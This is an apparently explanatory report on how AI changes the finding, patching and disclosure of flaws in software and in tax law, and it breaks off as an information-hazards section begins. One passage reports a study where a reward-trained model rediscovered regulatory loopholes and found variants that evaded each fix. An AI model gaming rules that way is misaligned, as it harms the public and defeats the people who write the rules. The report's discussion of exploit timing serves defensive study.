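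These counts still do not measure how much harm attackers did. One flaw in a widely used program can affect more people than a hundred flaws in obscure ones, and a flaw that attackers exploit once counts the same as one they exploit a million times.

The volume of repairs may also soon fall. Hendrix and Faler cite a November 9 Register headline in which Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux operating system, saw signs that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked. Steinhauer expects a similar rise and fall. He compares the outages to closing a bridge to fix a crack, which is a nuisance but much better than letting the bridge collapse.

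Torvalds is well placed to judge the flow of patches into Linux, but other software may be at an earlier stage. A peak may also be temporary, because a stronger model can find many flaws that an earlier one missed, as probably happened with Firefox. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, reportedly warned in mid-November that a "vulnerability tsunami" was still a few months away and that there would be too little time to patch critical infrastructure.

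Both readings can be right about different software. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, most users get the new version automatically and are safer than before anyone found the flaw. But servers running unsupported versions of PHP get no patch when its developers fix a flaw, and attackers learn that the flaw exists. The owners of those servers are worse off, at least until they upgrade them or switch them off. The overall effect depends on how many systems fall into each group, so the share of exposed systems that receive a fix is more useful than the count of CVE records.

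### Attempts to speed up repair

Much of the new money has gone to maintainers, although the amounts are small. In May the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant from Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project under the Linux Foundation. Laravel News' *The PHP Foundation Launches an Ecosystem Security Team* reports that the grant pays for one engineer to work full time for six months and helps fund the team's other work. The engineer spent the first month asking PHP projects what they needed, recruiting volunteers and arranging scans, according to the PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026). This work helps the many projects built around PHP, but it could not have done much about the shortage of people who understood the core of the language, because training such a specialist takes years.

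Free scanning helps maintainers who have time to act on the results. Patch the Planet led to fixes for two dangerous PHP flaws. But scans also create work, as curl's maintainers found when most of the vulnerabilities reported to them turned out to be ordinary bugs.

AI can both find flaws and write patches for them. Anthropic reported that customers of its scanning product had used a Claude model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. At about the same time, maintainers had patched only 97 of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to who owns the code. A company can change its own program as soon as its staff approve the patch, while an outsider has to persuade a volunteer to accept it. The 2,100 figure does not show how serious the flaws were or how many of the patches later failed. In DARPA's contest, where the organizers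 could check the patches, AI systems repaired 43 of the 63 planted flaws.

Large companies can also hire people to make repairs. Bank of America took on 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws that Mythos had exposed, Forlini reports. The bank has not said how many flaws they fixed. It was among the banks that had outages in November, but no public evidence connects its outage to the contractors' work. Few hospitals or town councils could afford even a thousandth as many people.

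Ranking costs much less. If attackers use only about 1.4 percent of published flaws, a perfect ranking would cut 100,000 repairs to about 1,400. In June, CISA issued a directive that sets deadlines for US federal agencies according to four questions:

- Can someone reach the affected system from the internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of those that attackers have already used?
- Could an attacker automate the whole attack?
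- Would the attacker gain partial or full control?

In the worst case, an agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether an intruder is already inside. That is a demanding target, given that staff at one federal agency took more than two weeks to install an available patch during a CISA test.

Businesses are moving in the same direction. Jason Lewkowicz of the consulting firm Accenture told Alspach that his clients at first gave about 80 percent of their attention to patching faster. He estimated that by October, 80 percent was going to rethinking their whole approach. Accenture sells advice on that rethinking, so his figures are partly a sales pitch, but the volume of 300 new records a day supports the change.

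No ranking will be perfect. A flaw joins the list of exploited flaws only after an attack, which is too late for the first victim. Rocky Giglio, who runs Cloud Security Pros, also warned Alspach that AI can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. A company that always leaves minor flaws for later may be accumulating the ones an attacker needs.

Testing has received less attention than the other steps, although a hurried repair can cause an outage if it isn't tested properly. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch will affect. A map of the organization's own dependencies would supply some of that information. KIberblick recommends reliable automated tests that staff can run after every update, so they can install fixes quickly and still notice when one breaks something.

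## Searching laws for loopholes: AI and the tax code

A loophole is a vulnerability in the law that lets someone profit at the public's expense in a way legislators did not intend. Programmers can run automated tests to see whether a change to a program broke anything, but legislators have no such tests for changes to tax law, so they may learn of a mistake only after taxpayers have used it.

### How two sensible rules made a tax shelter

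Some American companies used to hold large amounts of cash in foreign subsidiaries, where the profits had largely escaped US tax. The American parent owed tax if a subsidiary paid it the cash as a dividend or used the cash to buy US property, such as the parent's stock. For property, the law measured the taxable amount by the property's "basis", the cost that tax law assigns to an asset, which is normally what the owner paid.

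In a separate ruling in 1974, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, considered a company that had exchanged some of its own stock for most of another company's stock. The IRS ruled that the stock the company received had a basis of zero. This seemed harsh on taxpayers, because when an owner sells an asset with a zero basis, the whole price is taxable gain.

*Shelter Check* (Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek, 2022) describes how the accounting firm PwC later combined the two rules. A foreign subsidiary put its cash and some of its own stock into a new US company and received that company's stock in return. PwC said the 1974 ruling applied, so this stock had a basis of zero. If the subsidiary moved $100 million this way, the cash reached the United States and the parent's taxable amount was $0. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006, after the strategy came to light.

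An official who checked the 1974 ruling only against the case it was meant to settle would have found nothing wrong. The law professor Martin Ginsburg observed that every rule designed for use against taxpayers sooner or later works against the tax commissioner.

### Schneier's argument

Schneier, the security expert who criticized Project Glasswing, had applied this idea to rules of all kinds in the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). He compares the tax code to a program that computes the tax owed from a year's financial information. Both are very complex, largely because their parts interact, so we should expect tax law to contain mistakes, as software does. Some mistakes only do harm, such as an error in a 2017 US tax law that left some bereaved military families with unexpected bills of $10,000 or more. Others are vulnerabilities because taxpayers can profit from them.

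Tax lawyers and accountants already search for loopholes in the tax code, but AI could search much faster. Schneier imagined giving an AI system all the world's tax laws and telling it to minimize a multinational company's tax bill. He did not know whether it would find dozens of new loopholes or thousands, but he expected that people would find out within a decade.

Schneier's last step is repair. It can be unclear whether the legislature, the courts or the tax agency should close a loophole, and a new law can take years. Officials sometimes act quickly. When Americans tried to get around a new limit on deductions by paying their 2018 property taxes early, the IRS ruled on the practice before the end of 2017. But Schneier argues that no government could handle hundreds of new loopholes at once. Lobbyists also get some loopholes written into law, and better searching would not remove those.

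Schneier nevertheless expected defenders to win in the long run, because anyone could use the same AI to test a bill for loopholes before it passed. The dangerous period would come first, while older laws remained untested.

### Why a law is not a program

Courts, unlike computers, do not have to follow their instructions literally. Under the doctrine of "substance over form", American judges can look at what a transaction actually achieves. Many countries also have general anti-avoidance rules. *Can we rely on law*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that these let courts recalculate a taxpayer's bill to cancel the saving from avoidance. Lawmakers also leave some terms vague on purpose. The tax scholar Sarah Lawsky, writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2024), gives "gift" as an example.

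These protections also make a loophole hard to confirm. An AI model that finds a software flaw can often prove it by making the program crash, but there is no equivalent test for a tax strategy. Lawyers can only estimate whether a court would accept it, and they may disagree.

But a strategy can cost the government money even if a court would reject it. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) explain in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* that taxpayers may avoid penalties if they disclose a strategy and have a "reasonable basis" for it. Many such strategies would fail in court, and the people who use them hope not to be audited. Anti-avoidance rules also work one case at a time. *Can we rely on law* warns that courts could fall behind if AI gave many taxpayers different plausible arguments at once, although its author is optimistic that legal systems can cope if they adapt in time.

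### Shelter Check

Van Durme and colleagues proposed software, also called Shelter Check, that would search for tax avoidance strategies before taxpayers used them. A judge's clerk, a congressional aide or an IRS lawyer would upload a draft, and the software would look for ways to combine the draft with existing law to reduce someone's tax. The researchers say that in 1974 such a tool would have flagged the conflict between the zero-basis ruling and the tax on US property. The IRS could then have dropped the ruling or limited it to exchanges that involved only stock.

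Testing a draft for loopholes takes much less computing than searching all existing law. Suppose there are 100,000 statutes, rulings and cases, and a loophole can arise from just two of them. Testing a new ruling requires 100,000 comparisons, while searching the existing law requires checking almost 5 billion pairs. The researchers worry that large accounting and law firms can afford the bigger search more easily than the IRS or academics can.

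Tax lawyers would review each strategy the software found. If a strategy seemed plausible, the IRS could require taxpayers to report using it, or the government could change the rule. The researchers would rather get false alarms than miss strategies, because lawyers are good at rejecting bad strategies but not at foreseeing new ones. But false alarms take skilled people's time, as curl's maintainers found, and many tax specialists charge more than $1,000 an hour.

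### Can language models apply tax law?

A model has to apply rules correctly before it can reliably search them for loopholes. Researchers often test rule application with SARA, a set of 376 cases based on nine sections of the US tax code. Early models did poorly. GPT-3 made clear reasoning errors, and *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023) points out a wrong figure in OpenAI's demonstration of GPT-4.

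Recent results are uneven. *Imprompt* (2026) tested three models on SARA's 276 yes-or-no cases and took the majority answer. The models got 53 percent right when asked directly and 59 percent when a program led them through the rules step by step, compared with an average of 50 percent for guessing. The study compared ways to program models, so it does not show what the best models can do. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) reviews a wider set of studies and concludes that models are accurate enough for people to discuss using them in practice, but still have gaps in their reasoning.

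Even a perfect score on SARA would be weak evidence that a model can find loopholes. According to *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), SARA's creators edited the nine sections to be unambiguous and self-contained, whereas real loopholes often depend on ambiguity or on a rule elsewhere. Models may also have seen the answers in training, since SARA dates from 2020. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) therefore introduces a version with changed rules and numbers, so memorized answers no longer help.

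In a more relevant test, Blair-Stanek and colleagues reconstructed 36 past tax strategies, mostly from the IRS's public list of abusive ones. For each, they also wrote a version with one step changed so that the strategy could not work. They then asked four models whether each version was at least "viable", meaning that a taxpayer could make a reasonable legal argument for it.

| Model | Original strategies judged viable | Broken strategies judged viable |
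|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |

A tax expert would have rejected every broken version. The models classified nearly all the real strategies correctly partly because they tended to answer yes, so they would be poor at sorting good candidates from bad ones.

The researchers also asked two older models to devise their own strategies, and an expert graded the results. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully working strategy in 11 of 36 attempts and Claude 3.5 in 7. Each prompt supplied the relevant laws, the taxpayer's situation and the goal, so the models did not have to find the right rules among millions of words. Newer models would probably do better, but in real use they would still have to find those rules.

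One of o1-preview's strategies appeared to be new and received the top grade, which required it to work under the laws in the prompt. But the researchers later wrote, in an article excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026), that the strategy would probably lose in court and that taxpayers would likely have to report it. A strategy can satisfy a few selected provisions and still fail under the law as a whole. The researchers consider this one little danger to the Treasury but still a "wake-up call".

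### Loopholes in simulated regulations

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of rules in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They turned 32 real regulations into simulations and left out the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then trained a fairly small open model by rewarding it for good outcomes under the rules, without asking it to look for loopholes. The model rediscovered loopholes that 61 percent of the missing amendments had closed.

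This measures recall only for loopholes that regulators had already noticed. Public sources describe those loopholes, so the model may have remembered some of them. The untrained model found 54 percent when the researchers sampled many answers from it, so the special training mattered less than the headline result suggests. In 20 fictional rule systems with planted loopholes, the untrained model found 61 percent of the loopholes and the trained model found 52 percent. Memory of real cases cannot easily explain that result, although planted loopholes may be easier to find than natural ones.

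When the researchers added a rule to close each loophole, the model often found a variant that obeyed the new wording but kept the same basic trick. New loopholes were still accumulating after 100 rounds. This supports Schneier's concern about slow repair, but the simulations simplified how institutions respond, and a real court might have blocked some of the strategies.

### What Catala found in French law

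Catala is a programming language developed in France for turning legal rules into computer programs. *CUTECat* (2024) explains that Catala places the official text and the code side by side so that lawyers and programmers can check the translation together. The language is designed for laws that set out how to calculate an amount, such as a tax or a benefit, and that often state a general rule followed by exceptions.

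*Catala* (2021) describes a program that performs the whole calculation of French family benefits, which depend on how many dependent children a household has. Its results matched those of the government's official online simulator, but when the researchers inspected the code of OpenFisca, another program that calculates benefits, they found a discrepancy with their own. Such a discrepancy between two programs meant to apply the same law could cause a wrong payment, but it is not a loophole in the law itself.

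Later work found ambiguity in legal texts. A law may give someone one month to act without specifying which day falls one month after January 31. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes a Catala feature that checks whether the choice of day could change a program's result. Lawmakers could use the check to fix the wording before a dispute arises.

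In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) translated selected company and tax rules from several countries into code to look for an actual loophole. A search program then tried thousands of ways to organize a multinational company. The most profitable arrangements relied heavily on two Dutch tax provisions from the "Dutch sandwich", part of a notorious scheme that companies used from about 2000 to 2020. The researchers had chosen the scheme in advance and supplied the rules it needed, so the test does not show that the program could find an unknown loophole in a whole tax code. Translating a whole tax code would also be very expensive, and Lawsky (2024) argues in *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations* that law could never be entirely computer code.

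### Requiring people to report schemes

Tax authorities can already discover schemes more cheaply by making the people who use them report them. American taxpayers who use a strategy on the IRS's list must tell the agency or face penalties. They must also report some deals because of how an adviser sold them, for example if the adviser demanded secrecy or promised to refund part of the fee if the IRS won. These warning signs can reveal a scheme that no official has imagined. Britain and the European Union have their own disclosure rules, DOTAS and DAC6.

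The IRS list supplied 29 of the 36 strategies that Blair-Stanek and colleagues reconstructed, so human methods have documented many more real strategies than AI has. But the list does not show how many schemes went unreported, how long the listed ones ran before being listed, or how much tax the government recovered. Without those figures, nobody can determine what share of schemes mandatory reporting catches or fairly compare reporting with AI search.

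Van Durme and colleagues proposed extending the duty to strategies found with AI tools that are not available to the general public. They wanted to exempt ordinary research software, which seemed reasonable in 2022. But o1-preview was a public model, so their rule would not have covered the new strategy it produced.

### Far less evidence than for software

Outsiders can check many of AI's software findings against CVE records and released patches. The public evidence on AI and legal loopholes consists mainly of reconstructed past schemes, simulations and one apparently new strategy that would probably fail in court. It includes no case of a government closing a loophole because a model found it first.

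Larger counts can also mislead. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 flagged 312 ambiguities in 20 Greek laws. Many were vague phrases such as "reasonable timeframe", which can give officials useful discretion. The count does not show how many of the 312 ambiguities anyone could exploit.

The lack of public evidence does not prove that AI is bad at finding loopholes, because a tax adviser who found a valuable one with AI would have good reason to keep it secret. Software companies, by contrast, publish flaws so that customers will install the fixes. Shapiro (2026) argues in *Posting Through the Singularity* that machines can find loopholes before lawyers do.

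## Secrecy and timing in software: EternalBlue and the 90-day rule

A spy agency that finds a flaw in a popular program can use it only until the vendor repairs it, so the agency has the same reason to keep quiet as a tax adviser who finds a loophole. A security researcher who wants the flaw repaired also has to decide whom to tell and when. For both, the danger of waiting depends partly on the chance of rediscovery, when someone else independently finds the same flaw.

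### The flaw behind WannaCry

The NSA had a tool called EternalBlue that broke into computers through a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. The agency reportedly used EternalBlue for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen it. Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool.

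WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment, began spreading on May 12. EternalBlue let it spread between computers without anyone opening an attachment, and it reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the health service's trusts, which run hospitals and other care services, and staff had to cancel thousands of appointments.

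The patch was then 59 days old. Most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, which the patch covered, so their owners could have installed it. Windows XP no longer received free updates, and Microsoft offered a free patch for it only after the attack had begun. On June 27 a more destructive attack, NotPetya, also used EternalBlue to reach machines that were still unpatched.

If the NSA had told Microsoft when it first found the flaw, the patch would have been years old by the time of the leak, and far fewer computers would have lacked it. Installing the patch promptly in March and April would also have prevented much of the damage. Outsiders cannot weigh that damage against the benefits of secrecy, because the agency has not published what it learned by using the flaw. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities*, accept that intelligence agencies need some flaws for their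 work, but describe the two attacks as a reminder that criminals can exploit the same flaws if nobody patches them.

### Who decides what the government keeps

US officials make these choices through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from the Obama administration. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the vendor submits it to a board drawn from intelligence, military and civilian departments. The board considers how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how useful the flaw is for spying or police work, and how likely someone else is to find it. It then decides whether to tell the vendor or keep the flaw secret for now.

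According to Pindrop, a security company, critics say the review process is not comprehensive enough and gives agencies ways to avoid it. In 2016, for example, the FBI paid outsiders to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, then said it could not submit the flaw they had used for review because it had not bought the technical details.

The public also learns little about the results. The government has reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, but not how many it kept secret, so outsiders cannot calculate the share it disclosed. Trey Herr, then at Harvard's Belfer Center, told Pindrop that debating when the government should disclose flaws would not change how vendors behave, and that slow patching was half of the problem with WannaCry.

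### Three positions on when to publish

Some researchers favor full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw as soon as they find it. They argue that attackers may already know about it, so users should be able to switch off or shield an exposed system. They also expect a vendor to fix the flaw faster when its customers are worried. The policy poses the greatest risk to users who cannot protect themselves until a patch exists.

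Others would tell only the vendor and set no deadline. Usually only the vendor can write the patch, and attackers learn nothing from a private report. But the vendor can then postpone a difficult repair with few consequences. PHP's developers, for example, took about two years to fix the flaw raised in a 2024 audit.

Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder of a flaw tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. The best-known deadline is the 90 days set by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* reports that other teams, including Facebook's, adopted similar policies soon after Project Zero made its deadline automatic in 2020. From 2021, Project Zero gave vendors that met the deadline another 30 days before it published the details,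 so that users could install the patch.

Publication seems to make vendors release patches faster. Economists led by Ashish Arora studied records from the early 2000s and found that once a flaw was public, a vendor was about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. But publication also helps attackers. ITPro reports that hackers began scanning for vulnerable products from F5 Networks, a maker of network equipment, shortly after technical details of several critical flaws were published.

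In more recent figures from VulnCheck, about 23 percent of the exploited flaws counted in the first half of 2026 came under attack on or before the day of disclosure (Joos, 2026). Secrecy had failed to protect the people attacked before that day, while publication may have prompted the attacks on the day itself. Both sides of the argument can cite the figure because it combines the two.

### The odds of keeping a secret

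Suppose the chance that someone else finds a secret flaw is r each year. The chance that nobody else finds it is then 1 − r over one year and (1 − r)^T over T years.

| Yearly chance of rediscovery | Unfound after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 94% | 83% | 73% |
| 12.7% | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% |

The top row is close to a 2017 estimate from RAND. The other two rows draw on a Harvard study from the same year, where 12.7 percent is the overall rate and 20 percent is near the top of the range. An agency that kept 100 flaws for three years should expect others to find about 17 at the lowest rate and 49 at the highest. It would not know which ones, so it could not report only those and keep the rest.

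Herr told CyberScoop that if rediscovery is common, agencies should keep fewer flaws secret or examine each decision more aggressively. If it is rare, telling the vendor protects fewer people, because other attackers were unlikely to find the flaw. This reasoning leaves out theft, which is how EternalBlue got out, so even a very low rediscovery rate does not make a stockpile safe.

### Why the 2017 estimates disagree

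*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined 2,679 flaws, nearly all of them serious, in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. Of these, 340 (12.7 percent) had been rediscovered, meaning that at least two separate parties had reported the same flaw. The rate was 10.8 percent for Chrome, 14 percent for Firefox and 21.9 percent for Android.

These are revised figures. The abstract of the first version, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), gave a yearly rediscovery rate of 15 to 20 percent. The researchers then found that some of the duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's automatic testing software or one person reporting the same flaw twice. They checked the records by hand and published lower rates three months later. They also removed a section on flaws held by intelligence agencies. The original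 abstract had suggested that rediscovery of such flaws might explain up to a third of the previously unknown flaws detected in attacks each year.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND report, examined a small private collection of software flaws that vendors did not know about. About 5.7 percent became public through someone else's discovery within a year, and fewer than 1 percent within 90 days. On average, 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure.

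The two teams studied different kinds of flaws. Those in RAND's collection were probably harder to find, since people keep a flaw for private use only if they expect it to last. The Harvard team studied flaws reported to vendors, many of them by bounty hunters looking for quick results. An agency deciding whether to keep a flaw like EternalBlue should therefore give more weight to RAND's estimate, while a vendor with a new bug report should give more weight to Harvard's.

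Both estimates are probably too low. RAND could not count flaws that another country's spies had found and kept secret. The Harvard count stops when a patch comes out, because people then have little reason to report the flaw. Some projects also do not record duplicates. Two teams found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one.

The Shadow Brokers' leak allows a small check of how often others find flaws that the NSA holds. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already found and used one of the five serious flaws in the leak, then lost it when the vendor patched it. This gives a rediscovery rate of 20 percent, but the researchers warn against relying on it because nobody outside the NSA knows how many other flaws the agency held.

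The chance of rediscovery also changes over time. In the Android data, other people had reported 13.9 percent of the flaws within about a month of the first report, whereas a steady yearly rate of 21.9 percent would produce only 2 percent in that time. Patches may account for part of this difference, since they cut off later reports. But easy flaws also tend to be rediscovered quickly, so the flaws that remain secret are mostly difficult ones. Suppose half the flaws in a collection had a 2 percent yearly chance of rediscovery and the other half had a 38 percent chance. The average would be 20 percent, but 59 percent of the flaws would still be secret after three years, compared with 51 percent if every flaw had a 20 percent chance. A formula that assumes a steady rate can therefore understate the danger in the first weeks and overstate it for a flaw that has already stayed secret for years.

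### Many people asking similar models

If n people search the same program independently, and each has a chance p of finding a particular flaw in a given year, the chance that at least one finds it that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 percent, that chance is about 10 percent with ten searchers and 63 percent with 100. AI raises n by reducing the skill a search requires, and it raises p by letting each person search more code.

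People who use similar models do not search independently, however. If one model has found a flaw, similar models can evidently find flaws of that kind, so the next user is more likely to find it too. The users may also all overlook the same flaws. A flaw found by an AI scan is therefore unlikely to stay secret for long, while one that only a gifted specialist could find may be nearly as safe to keep secret as before.

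Maintainers reported many such collisions in 2026. Douglas Bagnall, who develops Samba, a program for sharing files between operating systems, estimated in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs were reported more than once. In the same mailing-list discussion, the Linux maintainer Greg KH (2026) wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. Linux's documentation now includes an instruction to treat flaws found with AI as already public. Linus Torvalds's reason, quoted in Tom's Hardware, is that such bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret".

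*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) ran a more controlled test, using 95 published flaws that the security company Aisle had found with AI. It gave ten small, cheap models the files containing each flaw, without describing the flaw, and let each model try four times. The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws, and together the ten models found 85. The flaws that every model missed were mostly in programs written in C.

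The researchers work for Aisle and chose flaws that AI had already found once, which favors a high score. They also told the models which files to read, removing much of the work of searching a large program. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), models received similar help but did much worse. GPT-5.5 found two of six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that other models may be unable to reproduce some of the strongest models' discoveries for a time.

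None of these figures is a yearly rate that can replace r in the formula. Bagnall gave a general impression of the reports one project received, and the two tests measured what models could find when someone pointed them to the right place. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but it has not published a number. The evidence supports a higher r than in 2017 for flaws that AI can find, but it does not show how much higher.

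Defenders, like spies, have to think about this. Garrity warned in June that other researchers would probably find many of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog, and that attackers might find some too. Until Anthropic reports a flaw it has confirmed, users are as exposed as they would be if a government had decided to keep the flaw secret.

### What a patch gives away

A patch changes only part of a program, so comparing the old and new versions shows what the programmer altered. If the new version checks the length of a message before storing it, the old version probably did not, and an overlong message might cause trouble in the old version. For open-source software, everyone can usually see the change before most users have received the update.

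Turning such a clue into a usable attack used to take a specialist days or longer. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero (2026) writes that language models have shortened this work so much that defenders should plan as if an attack could follow a patch immediately. Silvanovich calls this assumption "reasonable, though imperfect".

VulnCheck's median of 80 days from disclosure to first known attack is compatible with her assumption, because the median covers flaws of every kind, including many that attackers had little reason to hurry over, and dates each attack from when somebody noticed it. Her assumption is cautious for important software, which a skilled attacker has good reason to attack at once. VulnCheck's figures also do not show that attackers favor flaws found by AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild,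 Research Shows* reports that VulnCheck confirmed attacks on 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for other flaws.

Bagnall argues that faster attacks make it more important for everyone who distributes a program to release a patch at the same time, even if early secrecy has become less useful. Otherwise, attackers can learn from the first distributor's patch how to attack the other distributors' customers, as may have happened when a PHP fix came out early in October.

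### The end of the 90-day rule

On November 13, 2026, Project Zero announced shorter deadlines, and Anthropic did the same three days later.

| Starting date | Project Zero | Anthropic, high and critical flaws | Anthropic, other flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 13, 2026 | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| January 1, 2027 | 90 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| February 2, 2027 | 60 days | 30 days | 45 days |
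| January 3, 2028 | 30 days | 30 days | 45 days |

Project Zero is moving gradually because the vendors that receive most of its reports objected. They feared that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They also worried that staff would fix flaws with a deadline before more serious flaws that had none, and that vendors unable to meet the deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich expects the gradual schedule to be challenging but realistic.

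Project Zero will use one deadline for all flaws, while Anthropic gives vendors less time to fix serious ones. Silvanovich justifies the single deadline by arguing that a flaw's severity affects how much harm it can do, but not how likely attackers are to find it. Both approaches are defensible, since the expected harm from waiting is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage. A single deadline is also easier to automate, which helps now that Project Zero finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year.

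Project Zero and Anthropic also disagree about whether to wait after a patch before publishing details of the vulnerability. Project Zero has dropped its 30-day wait, because attackers can learn the details from the patch and the wait may give users a false sense of safety. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's wait from 45 days to 30. Waiting probably does little against a skilled attacker with a good model, but it may still hinder people who can copy a published attack but not develop one. Its value therefore depends on which group is more dangerous to users who update slowly.

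PHP's October repair took 71 days, so a strict 30-day deadline would have revealed the flaws 41 days before any fix existed. Under Anthropic's policy, a maintainer who is making progress can ask for another 14 days, and Anthropic may adjust the deadline further if a repair is exceptionally complex. Project Zero has removed most of its special cases but will still make rare exceptions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

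A finder can also publish part of the information early. In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each flaw within about a week of reporting it to the vendor (Willis, 2025). It names the vendor, the product and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Users learn that a patch is on the way and can ask the vendor about it, but attackers also learn which product is worth searching. AI has made that hint more useful since the trial began.

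### Publishing a fingerprint first

Anthropic's ledger reveals even less at the start. For each finding, Anthropic writes a document with the program's name, the location of the flaw, a description and the steps to reproduce it. It then calculates a hash of the document, which is a string of fixed length. The same document always produces the same hash, and changing even one comma produces a completely different one. Nobody can practically reconstruct the document from the hash.

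Anthropic first publishes the hash and a date. After it has reported the flaw to the maintainer, it adds the status and severity ratings. When the disclosure period ends, it normally publishes the document, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the hash published earlier. A short document would be easier to guess before then. If it contained only the name of a program, an attacker could hash a list of program names and look for a match.

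The ledger had 7,349 entries on November 2, 2026. That is more than the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported, because the ledger also includes findings Anthropic plans to report and keeps the hashes of findings the company has withdrawn or identified as duplicates.

A matching hash shows that Anthropic has not altered the document since publishing the hash. It doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious, because a mistaken report can have a valid hash too. It also doesn't show that an AI model found the flaw or that nobody else found it earlier. Anthropic explains that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. To prove the date, an outsider would need an independent copy of the ledger saved at the time.

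Anthropic could also have made findings that it never listed in the ledger, although it can't quietly hide a listed one that turned out badly, because it never removes a hash. The hashes reassure outsiders only if Anthropic eventually publishes the documents. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day deadline without any published details. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws were overdue and gave their maintainers another 30 days before publication.

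### Europe's reporting deadlines

Since September 11, 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies to tell the authorities about flaws that attackers are already exploiting and about severe security incidents. The Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Organizations that support open-source software have the same duty to the extent that they help develop such products.

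ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the timetable. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on a flaw is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. Reports go through a single online platform, which was running by mid-September, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026).

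These deadlines are for notifying the authorities, so a company does not have to publish or repair the flaw within 72 hours. A company that receives an AI-generated report of an unexploited flaw has no duty to report it under this rule, because the deadlines start only when the company learns of an attack. The rule applies to product makers, so it would not have required a spy agency to tell Microsoft about EternalBlue.

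The national response team that receives a report normally passes it to ENISA and to teams in other EU countries where the product is on sale. This helps them warn users, but it also gives more people information about a flaw that may have no patch. ENISA says the platform has security measures to keep reports confidential. The law also allows a delay, in exceptional circumstances, before the other teams receive the report.

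## Publication outside software: milk, influenza, the power grid and DNA screening

A software company can write one patch and send it to every customer, but nobody can do that for a milk supply or a power grid. A large transformer may take years to build and deliver, and thousands of farmers, truckers and dairies each control a small part of the milk supply. Someone who discovers a weakness in such a system may have no single owner to tell. Coordinated disclosure works badly here because a deadline of 30 or 90 days would pass long before anyone could finish the repairs. In four disputes since 2005, researchers, officials and editors still had to decide what to publish.

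### True information that can do harm

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) coined the term "information hazard" for the risk of harm from spreading true information. He distinguishes several forms, three of which matter most for vulnerabilities.

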